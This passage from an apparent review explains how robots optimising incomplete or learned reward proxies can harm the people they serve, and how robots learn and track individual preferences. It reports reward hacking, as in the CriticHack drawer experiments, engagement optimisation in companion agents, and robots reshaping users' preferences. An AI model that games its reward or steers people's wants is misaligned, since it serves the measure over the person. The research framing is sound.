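The theorem requires this set to be compact for every u. Roughly, this means that changing the world far enough in any one direction leads to states that are either infeasible or give the person utility below u. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the compactness condition is equivalent to the following result. For any u, any such incomplete proxy and any attribute k it leaves out, there is a level B such that, if the floor b_k is below B, complete optimisation eventually brings the person's utility down to u or lower.

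The proof that compactness leads to this outcome uses the same swap as Theorem 1. If the set is compact, one of its states has the highest proxy score. From that state, if the omitted attribute's floor is low enough, the robot can take a little from that attribute and give it to a measured one. This raises the proxy above its highest value in the set, so a robot that reaches the maximum proxy score must leave the set, and the person ends up with less than u.

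Lowering the floors in Ana's kitchen would not produce such a loss. Squares grow again below zero, so making quiet negative would use up resources instead of freeing them, and the theorem requires the cost to rise with every attribute throughout. For an example that does meet the conditions, suppose she cares about thoroughness t and quiet q, each measured from an ordinary level. The two can add up to at most 4, and her utility is

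$$U = 2 - 2^{-t} - 2^{-q}$$

Her utility is highest, at 1.5, when thoroughness (t) and quiet (q) are both 2. A robot that maximises thoroughness reduces quiet to its minimum. If that minimum is −3, thoroughness reaches 7 and her utility falls to about −6. If it is −10, thoroughness reaches 14 and her utility falls to about −1,022. The extra seven points of thoroughness add less than 0.01 to her utility.

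Her returns diminish on both attributes, which is the main idea behind Proposition 1. It gives three conditions that together are sufficient for compactness:

- the sensitivity of each attribute never rises as that attribute increases, and tends to 0;
- U and C are each a sum of separate terms, one per attribute;
- an extra unit of any attribute always costs at least some fixed amount η > 0.

Here the sensitivity is proportional to $2^{-s_i}$, both functions are sums, and every unit costs 1. This means that a spotless floor is worth little more than a clean one, and each further step towards constant noise is worse than the last.

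### How well do the assumptions fit a household?

The theorems describe only where complete optimisation leads, and Neth notes that they don't cover how fast the robot gets there. On the path in the table, Ana is at least as well off as at the start anywhere between the first row and the third, so she is harmed only in the last 1 per cent or so of the proxy's range. A weak optimiser would not harm her, provided it gives up quiet only in exchange for speed or thoroughness. But the model also allows a robot that gives up a lot of quiet for almost no gain in either, and that robot could harm her from the first minute.

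Resources also have to be scarce. A robot that starts at (1, 1, 5, 5) has effort to spare, because the squares sum to only 52. It can reach (5, 5, 5, 5) without making more noise. Real robots often have slack early in their development, which may be one reason a crude proxy works well at first. Better hardware can also create slack. A quieter motor might let the robot go faster without disturbing anyone.

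Unmeasured attributes can have floors, or lowest possible values. A vacuum cleaner can only get so loud, and a designer who limits an arm's force also limits how hard it can hit someone. Neth argues that the compactness condition is too weak to guarantee harm, because floors may be high enough to prevent it. Neth also considers the condition too strong, because it rules out every utility function with a lowest possible value, although a proxy can do harm even when there is a limit to how bad things can get. Neth suggests looking instead at whether the best feasible states keep at least some unmeasured attribute above its floor. If they do, Theorem 1 implies that complete optimisation misses the best state. Missing the best state doesn't necessarily leave the person worse off than before, but a designer could plausibly check this condition by asking whether Ana would accept no quiet at all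 in return for a faster robot.

For some people, the proxy and the goal are highest in the same state. Suppose one point of speed is always worth two points of quiet to Ben, and speed and quiet can total at most 5 points. His best state is then all speed and no quiet, which a robot that measures only speed will also reach. Neth uses a case with these numbers to show that proxy optimisation can be harmless without compactness. Attributes may also rise together, as when a smoother movement is both quieter and less likely to spill coffee. Maximising one then also increases the other, until they start to conflict.

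Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the person can gain if the robot leaves unmeasured attributes unchanged, or if the person can revise the proxy while the robot works. Each result needs further assumptions.

Adding the missing attributes doesn't solve the problem if their weights are wrong. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) studies proxies that rise with everything the person values but trade the attributes off differently. By its Theorem 6.1, if any state in the Pareto set is worth η to the person, some proxy of this kind leads to an outcome worth η or less. In Ana's kitchen, (10, 0, 0, 0) is in that set and is worth 10. A proxy that counts all four attributes but gives speed a hundred times the weight of each of the others leads to a utility of about 10.3, which is worse for her than the result of the proxy that ignored quiet and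 placement.

Cross and colleagues prove only that such proxies exist. They say that working out how likely training is to produce a bad proxy would require assumptions their model doesn't include. A designer who knows that Ana cares about quiet is unlikely to be wrong by a factor of a hundred.

### Finding the turning point

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Karwowski, Bai and colleagues measured how often optimising a proxy first raises the true reward and then lowers it. They built small simulated worlds, such as grids with a cliff along one edge, and drew pairs of reward functions at random. One served as the true reward, and mixtures of the two served as proxies. As they optimised each proxy with increasing pressure, the true reward fell from an earlier peak in 19.3 per cent of the experiments. Since the rewards were random, this isn't an estimate for household robots,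 whose designers choose proxies deliberately.

They explain this geometrically, describing a policy by how often it takes each action in each situation, with later steps given less weight. The policy's expected reward is a weighted sum of these frequencies, so each reward function corresponds to a direction in the space of frequencies. The possible policies fill a flat-sided region of that space. If the proxy's direction is less than 90 degrees from the true reward's, moving the policy straight along it increases the true reward at first. When the path reaches a side of the region, it has to turn and follow that side. Each turn takes the path further from the proxy's direction, and it may eventually start to lower the true reward.

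This leads to a rule for stopping. Suppose a designer is confident that the angle between the proxy R₁ and the true reward is at most θ. Training should stop as soon as

$$\frac{\text{gain in proxy}}{\text{change in behaviour}} < \sin(\theta)\,\lVert R_1\rVert$$

where ‖R₁‖ is the gain per unit of change when moving straight in the proxy's direction. With θ = 30 degrees, the robot stops once it gains less than half that rate. At that point its path is more than 60 degrees from the proxy, so it could be more than 90 degrees from the true reward.

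The same geometry applies to Ana's kitchen, with the four attributes in place of action frequencies. The proxy points along (1, 1, 0, 0) and her utility along (1, 1, 1, 1), which are 45 degrees apart. With θ = 45 degrees, the rule stops the robot at (5, 5, 5, 5). If the designer cautiously assumes 60 degrees, the robot stops earlier, at a utility of 19.3. If the designer assumes the proxy is perfect, the robot never stops early and Ana's utility is 14.14.

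In Karwowski and colleagues' experiments, the rule prevented every fall, but it lost between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward on average, depending on the environment. The rule is pessimistic because it stops when any reward function within the angle might start to fall, even if the true one would have kept rising. It also requires a known bound on the angle, and the guarantee no longer holds if that bound is too small. A designer could estimate the angle by comparing the proxy with a person's judgements of the robot's behaviour, but this raises all the difficulties of measuring satisfaction again.

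### A learned reward in a trained robot

*CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when a robot arm learns from Robometer, a reward model that scores its performance from camera images and the instruction. The task was to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. In simulation, training raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points from 17.2 per cent, but the robot also opened the upper drawer more often, up 10.9 points from 14.1 per cent of attempts. Training the same robot on the simulator's own record of task completion raised success by 13.9 points and barely changed wrong-drawer failures.

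They then ran the trained policies on a physical arm, with 120 trials for each row:

| Policy on the physical robot | Opened the middle drawer | Opened the wrong drawer instead |
|---|---|---|
| Before reward training | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained on Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Trained on task completion | 20.0% | 10.0% |

Robometer training added 6.7 successes and 15.9 wrong-drawer openings per hundred attempts, mostly in place of attempts that achieved nothing. Whether this made the robot better depends on how much its owner minds it opening the wrong drawer. If Ana keeps her letters in the upper drawer, and the robot opening it bothers her more than about 0.4 times as much as a success pleases her, the training leaves her worse off. A developer who looked only at the success rate would have seen an improvement.

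Checking the reward model's overall accuracy wouldn't have revealed the problem either. Robometer scored 0.85 at telling successes from failures, where 0.5 is chance, but only 0.54 at telling successes from wrong-drawer failures. The overall score was high because in most failures the robot made no progress, which was easy to recognise.

Luo and colleagues explain the result with a formula for training that penalises departures from the robot's initial behaviour. The best policy under such a penalty gives each course of action τ the probability

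$$\pi(\tau) \propto \pi_0(\tau)\,e^{r(\tau)/\beta}$$

where π₀ is the initial probability, r is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty. When β is large and optimisation therefore weak, an outcome becomes more common exactly when its average reward is above the average for all attempts. Successes averaged 0.64, wrong drawers 0.61 and all attempts 0.32, so both became more common at the expense of attempts that achieved nothing. Under strong optimisation, the outcomes with the very highest scores take over. In a separate set of drawer experiments, these were often wrong-drawer failures, and success itself fell.

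A second task, stacking a red cube on a block beside a decoy, shows that optimising a proxy doesn't always do harm. The initial policy chose a cube by its position, and Robometer tended to favour stacks from one of the two positions. Luo and colleagues predicted before training that wrong stacks would increase in one of three arrangements. Wrong stacks rose from 20 to 69 per cent in that arrangement and fell from 18 per cent to zero in the other two.

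Weak optimisation offered less protection on the drawer task than it does in Ana's kitchen. Wrong-drawer failures increased at every checkpoint as the policy moved away from its starting point, so training more gently only slowed the increase. Stopping early can't help a person for whom the proxy and the goal conflict from the first step. Changing the reward did help. Wrong-drawer failures no longer increased when Luo and colleagues scored each attempt on images in which they had put every object not named in the instruction back in its place.

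### Harm that arrives later

Ana would notice a noisy robot the same evening, but some harms take longer to appear. In *Loneliness as a Case Study for Social Reward Misalignment*, Adorno, Moharir and Kandala simulated a person whose loneliness drifts over time. Repeated comforting adds to a separate variable for accumulated harm. They compared agents trained to maximise engagement with agents trained on long-term well-being, and found that optimising engagement brought immediate relief but did not reduce the underlying loneliness.

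The simulation assumes that repeated comfort does harm, so it shows how an agent would behave if that were true. Data from people are less clear. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of social chatbots over time. At the follow-up, people who used a chatbot more intensely spent less time with others in person (coefficient −0.17, interval −0.27 to −0.08). However, intensity at the start did not predict later well-being (−0.01, p = 0.76), and the direct link between the two at the follow-up was weak (−0.06, p = 0.07). The claim in the paper's title is about an indirect route, in which chatbot use predicts less human contact and, through that, lower well-being. These are associations, and someone whose friends have moved away may turn to a chatbot for that reason. But they are enough to make engagement a doubtful objective for a companion robot. If Ingrid's care home judged a robot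 by how many minutes it talked with her, the robot would probably score best on days when she had no visitors.

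## How can a robot learn what one person prefers?

A designer who has never met Ana can only guess how much she values quiet. Reward learning reduces this guesswork by inferring a reward function from her choices, demonstrations, corrections or words. Interpreting each kind of evidence requires an assumption about how a person's behaviour reflects what she wants. If that assumption is wrong, the robot can learn the wrong preferences even from good evidence.

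### Choosing between two deliveries

In the simplest case, the robot shows Ana two deliveries of her mug and asks which she prefers. CoSpar used such comparisons to tune exoskeleton gaits. Suppose the robot scores each delivery from 0 to 1 on speed and quietness, and currently gives speed a weight of 1 and quietness 2. The quick delivery scores 0.8 on speed and 0.2 on quietness, and the gentle one scores 0.3 and 0.7. The quick delivery's reward is 0.8 + 2 × 0.2 = 1.2, and the gentle one's is 0.3 + 2 × 0.7 = 1.7.

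The Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, turns two rewards into the probability that a person chooses A over B:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{R(A)}}{e^{R(A)} + e^{R(B)}}$$

The prediction depends only on the difference between the rewards. Here the difference is 0.5, so the robot predicts that Ana will choose the gentle delivery about 62 per cent of the time. The other 38 per cent accounts for slips, moods and anything else the two features don't cover.

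Once she has answered, the robot changes the weights to make her answer more probable. A simple rule is

$$w_{\text{new}} = w + \alpha\,(1 - P)\,\big(\phi_{\text{chosen}} - \phi_{\text{rejected}}\big)$$

where P is the probability the robot had given to her answer, φ stands for the feature scores and α sets the size of the step. If α is 1 and she chooses the gentle delivery, the weights move from (1, 2) to about (0.81, 2.19), and the robot now expects that choice 67 per cent of the time. If she chooses the quick one instead, they move to about (1.31, 1.69), and the expected share of gentle choices falls to 55 per cent. The second answer was less expected, so it moves the weights further.

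Doubling both weights would raise the original prediction from 62 to 73 per cent without changing which delivery scores higher. Large weights can therefore mean that Ana cares a lot or that she answers very consistently, and her choices alone can't separate the two. Researchers often write consistency as a separate number, β, which multiplies the reward.

### What a demonstration leaves out

Ana could also take hold of the arm and show it what to do. In effect she is choosing one trajectory from all the possible ones, so the same idea applies. In the *noisily rational* model, the probability that she demonstrates trajectory ξ is

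$$P(\xi) \propto e^{\beta R(\xi)}$$

where ∝ means "is proportional to". If β is large, she nearly always demonstrates something close to the best trajectory. If β is 0, her movements carry no information about what she wants.

A single β implies that she is equally careful about everything. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, drop that assumption and give each feature its own β:

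$$P(\xi) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_i \beta_i\, w_i\, \phi_i(\xi)\Big)$$

In this version, a feature's weight, w, and the care taken over it, β, appear only as a product. If Ana doesn't mind how close the mug comes to her laptop, w is 0. If she minds a great deal but was concentrating on not spilling the coffee, β is 0. The product is 0 either way, so the robot can't tell an ignored feature from an unimportant one, and more demonstrations given in the same way won't help.

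People may also want something they can't or don't demonstrate. In a University of Massachusetts Lowell experiment described in ELSP's *Automatic estimation and evaluation of multi-objective human preferences for learning from demonstration*, users wanted the robot to move much more smoothly than they had moved it themselves, so copying their demonstrations faithfully would have produced a robot they liked less.

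### Deciding what to ask

Merker and colleagues' method, Ambiguity-Sensitive Querying (ASQ), looks for features that a person may have neglected and asks about them. If Ana is watching the cup, its tilt will be nearly the same in every demonstration. If she isn't thinking about the laptop, the arm may pass close to it one time and far from it the next. ASQ uses that variation as follows:

1. The robot records several demonstrations (ten in the simulations) and calculates the variance of each feature across them.
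2. It compares each variance with two reference distributions. Researchers build these beforehand by simulating demonstrators who attend to the feature and demonstrators who ignore it.
3. It works out which set of neglected features best explains the variances. With four features there are 16 possible sets.
4. It tells the person which features it is uncertain about, such as the distance to the laptop, and asks for more demonstrations that take them into account.
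5. It learns the weights from both batches. The first batch counts heavily for the features the person seemed to attend to, and the second for the features the robot asked about.

Suppose the distance to the laptop varies by an amount that is eight times as likely if Ana neglected the laptop as if she attended to it. If both possibilities were equally likely beforehand, the probability that she neglected it is 8/9, or about 89 per cent. The robot can't tell from the variance whether she forgot about the laptop or doesn't care about it, so it asks.

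Each extra feature doubles the number of sets, so Merker and colleagues first had a language model, GPT-5.2, remove irrelevant features. They asked it whether a typical human would consider each feature necessary for the task and told it to reject the feature if the answer was unclear. This sensibly removes the distance to an apple. But if Ana hates the arm passing over an open bowl of food, the robot will never ask her about it, which is an odd weakness in a method for learning one person's preferences. Low variance can also mislead. If the laptop always stands in the far corner, the distance to it may hardly change, and Ana will appear to have been careful about that distance.

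In a user study, twelve people taught a real robot arm to carry a mug to the edge of a table. Merker and colleagues varied what happened before the robot asked for three more demonstrations:

| Before the request, the robot | Average change in reward | Workload score | Participants who liked it best |
|---|---|---|---|
| did nothing | −0.018 | 28.1 | 2 |
| showed the path it would take | −0.016 | 28.3 | 5 |
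| named the feature it was uncertain about | +0.021 | 25.6 | 5 |

A change of 0.021 is about 2 per cent of the gap between the worst and best trajectories in the test set. The advantage over the other two requests was statistically significant, but the differences in workload and liking were not. Some participants preferred to see the robot's path because it gave them something concrete to correct.

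The improvement also depended on weighting the demonstrations on the assumption that people were concentrating on the feature the robot had named. Without this weighting, the same demonstrations lowered the reward by 0.017. When Merker and colleagues applied the weighting to all three conditions, the differences between them were no longer significant. So the benefit came largely from knowing what people were attending to, and it's unclear how much the demonstrations themselves improved.

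In Merker and colleagues' study, the robot always named the right feature, so the study tested the robot's question but not its ability to detect that feature. Everyone was also given the same four aims, such as keeping the mug away from people. The study therefore shows whether people can convey an assigned preference, which is easier to score than one of their own.

Participants could misunderstand the guidance even when it named a feature. When told that the robot was uncertain about distance to the laptop, some participants demonstrated a safe working distance and came closer than they had before, while others steered as far away as possible. The standard deviation of that distance more than doubled, from 0.062 with no guidance to 0.137.

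### Corrections and words

A correction takes less planning than a demonstration, because the person only has to improve on what the robot is already doing. If Ana pushes the arm away from her laptop, she prefers the new path to the one the robot had planned, even if the new path isn't her ideal. The robot can therefore treat the push as a comparison between the two paths and update the weights as before.

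But a push usually changes several features at once. Suppose Ana's push moves the mug 0.5 units further from the laptop and 0.3 units closer to Ben. The update raises the weight on distance from laptops and lowers the weight on distance from people, although she wasn't thinking about Ben.

When a person chooses to correct a robot is also evidence of what they prefer. In *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) used 876 corrections from 120 people and drew comparisons from the periods before and after each correction. They inferred that the path after the correction was better than the one the robot had planned. For the period before the correction, they tried assuming either that the person thought the robot's behaviour was getting steadily worse, or that the person thought it had improved up to some point and then got worse.

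Comparisons from after the intervention were particularly good for inferring the person's goal, while those from before it did well at predicting corrections. Combining them worked well for both tasks, including for people whose corrections Wang and Fitzgerald had left out of the training data. The two tasks were proxies, because nobody could check the results against what the 120 people really valued. Timing is also a noisy signal at home, where someone may intervene late because she has just looked up from her screen.

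Words can be quicker than either. "Not so close to my laptop" identifies one feature and a direction, which a push does not. It doesn't specify how far is far enough or how much time Ana would give up for the extra distance. A robot could use the sentence to narrow down the plausible weights, then settle the rest with comparisons. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) lists several systems that learn from language, including Promptable Behaviors (2024), which combines plain-language descriptions with demonstrations and other feedback in a single reward with several objectives. The robot must also act on what it is told. The policies in LIBERO-PeRM often failed to follow preferences stated outright, until Li and colleagues fine-tuned one on matching demonstrations.

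### Features that matter only sometimes

Ana may want more room around a hotter stove, but her wish to avoid burnt equipment is the same at every temperature. *Context Matters* (Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu, 2025) keeps the weights the same and adjusts the features, because learning a new set of weights for every temperature would take many more questions.

Their *calibrated feature* takes the raw distance and the rest of the scene and gives a value from 0 to 1 for how appropriate that distance is in that scene. With the stove off, it might give 1 everywhere. With the stove on high, it might give 0.2 beside the stove and 0.9 at the end of the counter. If the weight is 2, moving from beside the stove to the end of the counter adds nothing when the stove is off and 1.4 when it is on high. The Bradley-Terry formula then predicts that Ana will choose the distant position 50 per cent of the time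 with the stove off and 80 per cent with it on high.

The robot shows the person two scenes and asks in which one it better respects the distance from the stove. She can also answer that they are equal, which teaches the robot that distance doesn't matter when the stove is off. A small neural network learns the calibrated feature from her answers. The robot then needs ordinary comparisons only to set the weights, and it can reuse the feature in other tasks.

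In simulations, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues gave their method and the alternatives the same number of questions in advance, followed by five ordinary comparisons. Their method then predicted 75 to 86 per cent of simulated users' preferences, depending on the task, while the best alternative predicted 65 to 75 per cent.

The twelve participants who worked with the stove and the knives then taught the method their own preferences. One wanted knives very far away, forks at half an arm's length, and spoons and spatulas about a hand's length away. Another wanted a zone around the person that no utensil should enter, with a larger zone for sharper utensils. A third wanted the robot's hand further from a hotter stove "except when there's a spatula in hand", so for that person the stove's importance depended on both its heat and whether the robot was holding a spatula.

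Participants inspected coloured maps of what the robot had learned and rated how well it matched their preference, on a scale from 4 to 28. The unadjusted feature scored 12.3 on average. The calibrated one scored 19.4 after 25 questions, 22.3 after 50 and 22.7 after 100. The researchers expected 100 questions to take eight to ten minutes, so most of the benefit came in the first five minutes. They had also told participants which circumstance to think about, such as the stove's heat, whereas at home somebody would first have to notice that it matters.

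### From one task to the next

The calibrated-features method assumes that a person's underlying preference stays the same while circumstances change how it applies. The Lowell experiment suggests that the preference itself may change between tasks. People first demonstrated one task, such as putting dishes into a dishwasher, while the robot estimated their preferences over several rounds. They then demonstrated another, such as closing the dishwasher, and the robot tried to reuse what it had learned. According to ELSP, preferences varied from task to task, most clearly in how smooth people wanted the motion to be. They also varied from person to person.

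A rich enough calibrated feature might be able to account for the task as another circumstance, but the robot would then have to learn how each task changes each feature, so much of the work would remain. The Lowell tasks were short and involved only a robot arm, so some preferences may carry over better than smoothness did. For now, a robot that has learned how Ana likes her mug delivered can use that as a first guess about how she wants the dishwasher loaded, but it will probably need to revise it.

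### Sparing the person effort

If Ana has to teach many tasks, it matters which options the robot shows her. One established method chooses them by *information gain*, the amount the robot expects to learn from her answer. It picks options that look clearly different but have about the same reward by the robot's current estimate, because her answer then indicates which one should have the higher reward.

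Dennler, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Improving through Interaction*, point out that as the estimate improves, the options that tie on it become ones Ana finds mediocre. She may teach for ten minutes and make real progress, yet the robot still shows her deliveries she doesn't much like.

Another method, CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy), samples options at random around a central one and moves the centre towards those the person ranks highly. The options improve, but they soon look so alike that the person has to guess how to rank them. Dennler and colleagues' method, CMA-ES-IG, samples many candidates in the same way, sorts them into one cluster for each option it will show, and shows the middle of each cluster, so the options keep improving but the person can still tell them apart.

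The robot learns from a ranking of three options by treating it as two choices, in which the person first picks her favourite of the three and then the better of the other two. A version of the Bradley-Terry formula gives the probability of each choice.

Fourteen people aged 19 to 32 tried all three methods. They taught a robot arm to hand over a marker, a cup or a spoon, and they taught a small tabletop robot called Blossom to express happiness, sadness or anger through gestures.

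| Method | Ease of use (0–8) | Perceived adaptation (0–8) | Average rank (2 is best) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMA-ES-IG | 5.50 | 5.18 | 1.48 |
| CMA-ES | 4.87 | 4.69 | 0.89 |
| Information gain | 5.13 | 4.48 | 0.63 |

CMA-ES-IG did significantly better on every measure except ease of use compared with information gain. The adaptation score reflects how much participants agreed with statements such as the robot "has become more competent over time because of my interaction with it". *Improving User Experience in Preference-Based Optimization of Reward Functions for Assistive Robots* (Dennler, Shi and colleagues, 2024), an earlier account of the same experiment, lists these statements.

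A robot that seems to be learning has not necessarily learned more. The study described the handovers with four features and the gestures with six. In simulations with four features, information gain recovered users' weights slightly more accurately than CMA-ES-IG, with an average cosine similarity of 0.93 compared with 0.88. CMA-ES-IG was more accurate with 16 or 32 features, scoring 0.52 to information gain's 0.37 with 32. It also produced 32-feature options in about five milliseconds, while information gain took over six seconds. Participants may therefore have preferred the method that learned a little less about them, although people who enjoy teaching a robot may also keep teaching it for longer.

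### Learning from many people at once

A robot can also save Ana time by starting from what other people have taught. Pooling everyone's answers into one reward function gives it the average user's preferences again, while fitting a separate function to each person leaves it very little data to learn from. A compromise is to share most of the model and give each person a code, a short list of numbers that adjusts the model's predictions to that person. Kim and colleagues compared these three approaches with another compromise, putting similar people into groups.

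PREC first trains a network on everybody's movement clips without using the labels, so that mistaken labels can't affect it. It then sets up a few reward functions and assigns each user to the one that best predicts that user's labels. It retrains each function mainly on its members' labels, then repeats the assignment and retraining. Users outside a group keep a small influence on its reward function, which keeps the function from fitting the quirks of a small group too closely.

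Kim and colleagues tested this on simulated walking and running robots. Thirty scripted users each marked 50 or 100 clips as good or bad. With three or five groups, PREC gave users higher average satisfaction than the pooled, individual and personal-code models. It also did better for the least satisfied 30 per cent. This pattern largely held when the researchers corrupted 16 or 28 per cent of the labels. They attribute the personal-code model's failure to the small amount of data per user, so that model might outperform PREC with more data.

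PREC distinguishes between groups but not between individuals within a group. Suppose Ingrid labels 50 clips, and the first group's reward function gives each of her labels a probability of 0.7, while the second group's gives 0.6. Her labels together are more than 2,000 times as likely under the first function, so PREC assigns her to that group with near certainty, even though neither group describes her especially well.

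Kim and colleagues want few reward functions partly because someone has to check each policy that results. In the United States, powered exoskeletons for medical use require software validation and clinical evaluation, which are easier for a company to do for five policies than for thousands. A robot could start with the reward function for Ingrid's group and adjust it based on her choices, but then someone would have to check one more policy.

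### What the learned reward still misses

A reward function learned from Ana is still a proxy, and it can only use the features the robot has. Park and Collins (2026), in *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, examined this in simulations of assistive devices such as exoskeletons. Their method learns how each setting affects the wearer and how the wearer values those effects. Errors in predicting preferences rose sharply when they hid some outcomes that the simulated users cared about, but only modestly when they added outcomes that the users didn't care about.

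Suppose Ana always chooses the quieter delivery, but the robot has no feature for noise. Quiet deliveries tend to be slow, so the robot infers that she likes slowness. More choices of the same kind make it more confident in that mistake. If Ana then buys a model with a silent motor, it will still move slowly.

Park and Collins recommend keeping any outcome that is moderately plausible and leaving out those there is little reason to include. ASQ's filter instead drops features of unclear importance. With more features, the robot needs more answers to learn their weights. With eight outcomes, Park and Collins' best way of choosing questions needed 413 comparisons to reduce the error to 10 per cent, while random questions needed 958. At two minutes of walking each, 413 comparisons would take almost 14 hours. About 50 were enough when the test left out comparisons between nearly equal options,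 and that may be all a wearer needs for many purposes.

The model of choice can be wrong as well as the features. Most reward learning assumes that people weigh uncertain outcomes by their actual probabilities, but people tend to give rare disasters more weight than that. Tung, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes*, use a formula from behavioural economics in which a person treats a probability p as if it were

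$$w(p) = e^{-(-\ln p)^{\gamma}}$$

With γ = 0.5, their value for strongly risk-sensitive users, a 1 per cent chance counts as 11.7 per cent.

Suppose the laundry robot can squeeze past Ingrid in the corridor or wait. Waiting is worth 0.5 to her. Squeezing past is worth 1 if all goes well, but it carries a 1 per cent chance of a bump, which is worth −20. Squeezing past comes to 0.99 − 0.20 = 0.79 using the actual probabilities, which is better than waiting. But it comes to about 0.90 − 2.34 = −1.44 using Ingrid's weights, so she wants the robot to wait.

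If Ingrid keeps choosing to wait, a robot that assumes she uses the actual probabilities can explain her choices only by inferring that a bump is worth −49 or worse to her. That penalty is too large in other situations. When the chance of a bump is 30 per cent, Ingrid gives it a weight of about 33 per cent, close to the real figure, so she counts the risk as a loss of 6.7 points. The robot counts it as a loss of at least 14.7 points, which makes it more than twice as cautious as she would want.

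Tung and colleagues tested this in preliminary experiments with simulated users whose robot chose how to move among pedestrians. When the users overweighted rare harms and felt losses more strongly than gains, a learner that accounted for both tendencies chose better actions than a standard learner. It kept improving with more data, and the standard learner did not catch up. When the users followed the actual probabilities, the standard learner did better because it had fewer quantities to estimate.

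Even after separating Ingrid's values from her weighting of risk, the robot must still decide what to do. It could use her value of −20 with the actual probabilities and squeeze past, treating her extra caution as a mistake. Or it could wait, because she would dread a bump the whole time it was passing, even if none came. Her choices would be the same whether her caution was a mistake or came from dread, so somebody would have to ask her.

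## What should a robot do when preferences change, or when it changes them?

Most methods for learning Ana's preferences assume that her preferences stay the same while the robot learns. If she chooses the gentle delivery in March and the quick one in June, the robot treats the difference as noise and estimates a preference somewhere in between. But she may have changed her mind, as exoskeleton wearers sometimes did about comfort within a single trial. The robot's response should depend on what caused the change.

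### Four causes of change

Preferences *drift* when they change without anyone deciding to change them. For example, Ingrid's shoulder stiffens over the winter, and she starts to want help with her sleeves.

*Learning* changes what a person asks for by changing what she knows. If Ana finds out that her table scratches easily, she'll ask for slower deliveries, even though she has always cared about the table.

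In *deliberate revision*, a person decides to change what she pursues. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to disregard that instruction and order fast food.

A robot can also change what someone wants. If it dresses Ingrid every morning because that is faster, she may stop wanting to dress herself.

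When a person's preference changes through drift or learning, the robot should usually follow the new one. Alice's case is harder because she asked the assistant to resist her later preferences. It is harder still when the robot influenced the change, since Ingrid's new preference for being dressed can't by itself justify the robot's behaviour that produced it.

A record of choices often doesn't show why they changed. If Ingrid accepts help that she refused in the autumn, the cause could be her shoulder, advice from a physiotherapist, a decision to save her strength for the afternoon, or three months of a robot reaching for her sleeves first. Carroll and colleagues add that reward learning also picks up moods, beliefs and appetite. Someone who has just had breakfast doesn't want another, but it would be odd to call that a change of preference. They therefore use *cognitive state* to mean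 everything about a person that affects how she rates what the AI system does.

### Keeping a memory up to date

Liang, Kruk and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback*, designed a system for preferences that change over time. For each user it keeps a memory of short notes in ordinary language, such as "favourite drink is Coke", and it works as follows:

1. When a request arrives, the system retrieves the few notes closest in meaning to the request and the scene.
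2. If the request is ambiguous and no note settles it, the system asks the user and stores the answer before acting.
3. It acts on the request, the notes and any answer.
4. If the user objects to the result, a language model decides whether the objection contains a preference worth keeping and condenses it into a note.
5. The system compares this note with the most similar one in memory. If they are similar enough, the language model merges them into an updated note that replaces the old one. Otherwise the system adds the new note.

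In Liang and colleagues' example, the system first learns that a user named Kate likes Coke. When it brings her one while she is sleepy, she tells it that she prefers tea when sleepy, and it stores the exception. Later it brings her tea when she is sleepy, but she has since switched to coffee, so she corrects it again and it updates the exception.

The system asks questions only when it is unsure, so it doesn't ask when an outdated note makes it sure. Liang and colleagues prove that if preferences can switch and the system never gets feedback after acting, its expected number of mistakes grows in proportion to the number of requests. If it corrects its memory after the first mistake that follows each switch, it makes about one mistake per switch. For example, if Kate's favourite drink changes three times in a thousand requests, she gets about three wrong drinks. The proof assumes that her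 requests are otherwise unambiguous and that each correction reveals the right action.

The researchers tested this on simulated household and office tasks with 40 users played by language models. The system learned each user's preferences and then took a test without feedback. The researchers then changed every user's preferences, let the system learn again, and repeated the test.

| Feedback available while learning | Correct before the change | Correct after the change |
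|---|---|---|
| None, and no memory | 32.3% | 44.8% |
| Questions before acting | 54.1% | 35.7% |
| Corrections after acting | 67.9% | 68.3% |
| Both | 70.5% | 68.8% |

In the household tasks, the system with questions alone did worse after preferences changed than a system with no memory. In a second set of tests, on online shopping, the system with questions alone did better, scoring 56.0 per cent after the change against 27.0 per cent with no memory. Adding questions to corrections in the household tasks barely changed the final score, though it spared users many early mistakes. Even with both, the system got nearly a third of the tasks wrong.

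Real users' preferences would probably be harder to track. The simulated users told the system when it made a mistake, and the researchers changed the simulated users' preferences all at once. A real person who rates a conversation highly to please the researchers may also accept the wrong tea without correcting the robot.

A correction can also apply only at the time it is given. Kubota, Pourebadi and colleagues (2021), in *Somebody That I Used to Know*, note that many people with dementia become more confused, anxious and agitated late in the day. If a resident waves away her favourite music at six in the evening and the robot overwrites its record that she likes it, it won't play that music the next morning either. The robot should have recorded the time of day with her refusal, but she may not be able to explain that the time mattered. The robot also has to change how it communicates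 as dementia progresses. Spoken reminders that suit someone in the early stages stop working in the late stages, when physical cues and non-speech sounds are more appropriate.

To handle preference changes that nobody reports, Andriella and colleagues suggest that a robot rely less on records as they age, and occasionally try an alternative or ask whether an old inference still holds. They warn that unpredictability can be stressful for some people, such as autistic children, so the robot should introduce novelty gradually.

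A robot that updates its memory whenever a person's preferences change will also record the changes it caused. If Ingrid stops wanting to dress herself because the robot always did it for her, the updated note will be accurate, and the robot will have even more reason to keep dressing her.

### A model in which the robot can change the person

Researchers often describe a task for a robot as a Markov decision process. This consists of the states the world can be in, the actions the robot can take, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward function. Carroll and colleagues extend it to a *Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process*, or DR-MDP, which they write as

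$$\langle S, \Theta, A, T, R_\theta \rangle$$

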